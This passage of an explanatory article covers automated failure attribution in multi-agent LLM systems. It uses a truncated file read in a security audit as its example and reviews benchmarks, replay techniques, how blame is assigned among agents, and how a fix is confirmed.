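| Full trace and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Trace without agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Trace without inputs or metadata | 54% | 17% |

Metadata here includes the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and a description of the system. Removing both the metadata and the inputs cut accuracy in identifying the step by almost half and accuracy in identifying the agent by less than a fifth. A trace with OpenTelemetry's default settings contains even less information, since it also leaves out the outputs.

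All the figures in the table come from experiments in which GPT-4o was given either the correct answer to the task or whether the code had passed its tests. When given the full trace without this information, it found the step in 26.1 percent of runs. An owner who audits route files rarely has a list of correct verdicts and may not know that the run failed.

Errors near the beginning of a long run are the hardest to find. In Magentic-One's runs, GPT-4o located 52 percent of the decisive steps in the last third but only 8 percent of those in the first. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning mistake becomes visible only after later work fails. The route audit avoids much of this problem because each file has its own short branch. Its trace may contain 165 entries, but once the owner suspects file 17, they need to closely check only the sub-agent's two model calls, its one read,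 and the merge.

### Who is responsible for file 17

When a later agent has the job of checking for the kind of mistake that an earlier agent made first, and misses it, TraceElephant blames the later agent. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent invents a fact and a verifier overlooks it two steps later. They blame the verifier because the run could still have succeeded until then.

For file 17, the answer therefore depends on what each agent had to do.

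| Design of the audit | Who gets the blame |
| :- | :- |
| The orchestrator only merges the verdicts | The sub-agent that read file 17 |
| A verifier has to compare the lines read with the file on disk, and doesn't | The verifier |
| A verifier only has to judge whether the verdict follows from the tool output | The sub-agent, since the verifier did its job |

Changing one sentence in a delegation can thus move the blame, even if what happened to the file stays the same. The rule helps the owner find the last safeguard that should have worked, but in the original run it puts the blame on a sub-agent that could not have detected that its text was incomplete. The most useful repair is to the file-reading tool, which silently dropped half of the file.

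### Better scores on different tests

Programs and newer models have since found the decisive step more often, but on different tests. In cells with two numbers, the first is for Who&When's shorter runs and the second is for its longer runs.

| Method | Benchmark | Correct agent | Correct step |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| StepFinder | Who&When | Not reported | 29.6% / 23.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Who&When | 65.1% / 67.9% | 52.4% / 35.7% |
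| Claude Opus 5 | Who&When | 66.7% / 82.1% | 50.8% / 35.7% |
| ASCon | TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| ASCon, no further training | Who&When | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with ASCon's predictions | Who&When | 67.4% | 43.5% |

In *StepFinder*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score every step of a run. It takes 0.61 seconds for one of the shorter runs. The scores are more useful for making a shortlist than for identifying the one step at fault. An auditor could start with the three highest-scoring steps, which included the one at fault in 60.3 percent of the shorter runs and 30.5 percent of the longer ones.

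ASCon, a small model introduced by Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) in *ASCon*, has the highest step accuracy in the table, but it got that score on TracerTraj, whose training data resembles its test data. *AgenTracer* describes labelling the failures in TracerTraj by replaying runs and by inserting errors into them. ASCon was not trained on Who&When, and there it found the right step only a third as often. Its predictions still helped a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3 to 43.5 percent when it received them along with the trace.

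The results for GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026). The percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 shorter and 28 longer runs, so the scores on longer runs are rough. The study also found that small open models contain more information about the faulty step than their answers reveal. Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14.3 percent of the shorter runs, but a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations found it in 47.6 percent. The classifier needs labelled failures for training and access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

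A high score may also reflect how the benchmark makers created the errors. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting one error. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a word-based classifier that processed each step without comparing it to the others. It found the inserted error in every run from one system and 95.2 percent of the runs from another, because the inserted text used recognisable wording.

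Natural failures, the mistakes agents make on their own, lack such clues. On a benchmark that mixes inserted and natural errors, a similar classifier found 65.7 percent of the inserted errors but only 20.0 percent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1 percent of the inserted errors and 54.5 percent of the natural ones. The two methods tied overall, so the total score doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was much better at finding natural errors.

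An error's position alone can be enough to identify it. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step as the error was right in 67 to 96 percent of cases in their data. Most of those agents had given up, and the label marked the point where they stopped. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1 percent), and for those, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

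### Replaying from the suspected step

Replay tests a suspected cause by changing it and running the agent again. TraceElephant's method starts with up to three suspected steps, and for each one the model predicts what a correct output would look like. The software repeats the run up to that step, alters the step's input to prevent the suspected error, and checks the next three steps. It doesn't finish the task, because later faults might still make the run fail. A successful replay therefore shows that the behaviour improved, not that the whole run would have succeeded. Replay raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step by 3.0 percentage points, or about seven of the 220 runs.

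The owner can replay the whole branch for file 17. They restore the code version from the audit, give the same model the original task with one of three tool results, and let it write a verdict.

| Tool result | Expected verdict if the cut caused the error |
| :- | :- |
| Lines 1 to 100, as before | Safe |
| All 200 lines | Unprotected route on line 150 |
| Lines 1 to 100, followed by 100 lines of harmless code | Safe |

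The first replay checks that the error recurs when nothing is changed. If the sub-agent still returns a verdict of safe in the second, it also has trouble recognising an unprotected route, and fixing the tool won't be enough. The third checks whether longer text alone changes the sub-agent's answer. Each version should run several times because the same input can produce different replies.

This replay is simple because reading a file changes nothing. An agent that edits code also changes the files that later steps depend on, so the owner has to restore those too. Restoring the files may not be enough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restarted each one five times. With seeded random numbers, the five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools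 failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent.

The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Restoring it made all 24 match. The experiment used no language model, and the differences never changed the final score, so their effect on a real agent is unknown. The experiment still shows why the owner should compare an unedited replay with the original trace, not just with other replays.

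The choice of model for replaying a run also matters. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) looked for the step where an intervention would help a failed agent most. In a simulated web shop, intervening at steps chosen by replaying the agent's own model raised its reward by 0.17, compared with 0.10 for steps chosen using another model. In a household game where the best repair was usually obvious, the chosen steps were mostly the same. An owner who audits a run by replaying it with a newer model may therefore find a repair that suits the newer model better than the one that made the mistake.

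### Confirming the fix

The owner can choose a repair without knowing exactly what caused the failure. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) reports that an author's check agreed only weakly with the existing labels on the exact cause of a failure, at 0.33, but agreed more closely on the type of repair. For file 17, the owner needs to add the missing login check on line 150, correct the report, and stop the tool from cutting files without a notice. The earlier check on cited lines guards against another tool that does the same.

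Rerunning the audit on file 17 is a weak test by itself, because the owner has just repaired the route that the sub-agent missed. A better test is to audit the earlier copy of the application with planted errors, several of them near the ends of long files. The owner has to start a new workflow for this instead of resuming the old one.

The number of reruns needed to confirm a fix depends on how often the fault appears. If a tool always stopped reading at line 100, one complete read of a longer file shows that this limit is gone. For a fault that appears in one run out of five, five clean reruns would happen 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵) even if the fault were still there, and it takes 14 to bring that below 5 percent.

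Finally, the owner can search the traces of earlier audits for cut-off reads. The tool may have cut off other files in those audits, and the reports would list those files as safe too.
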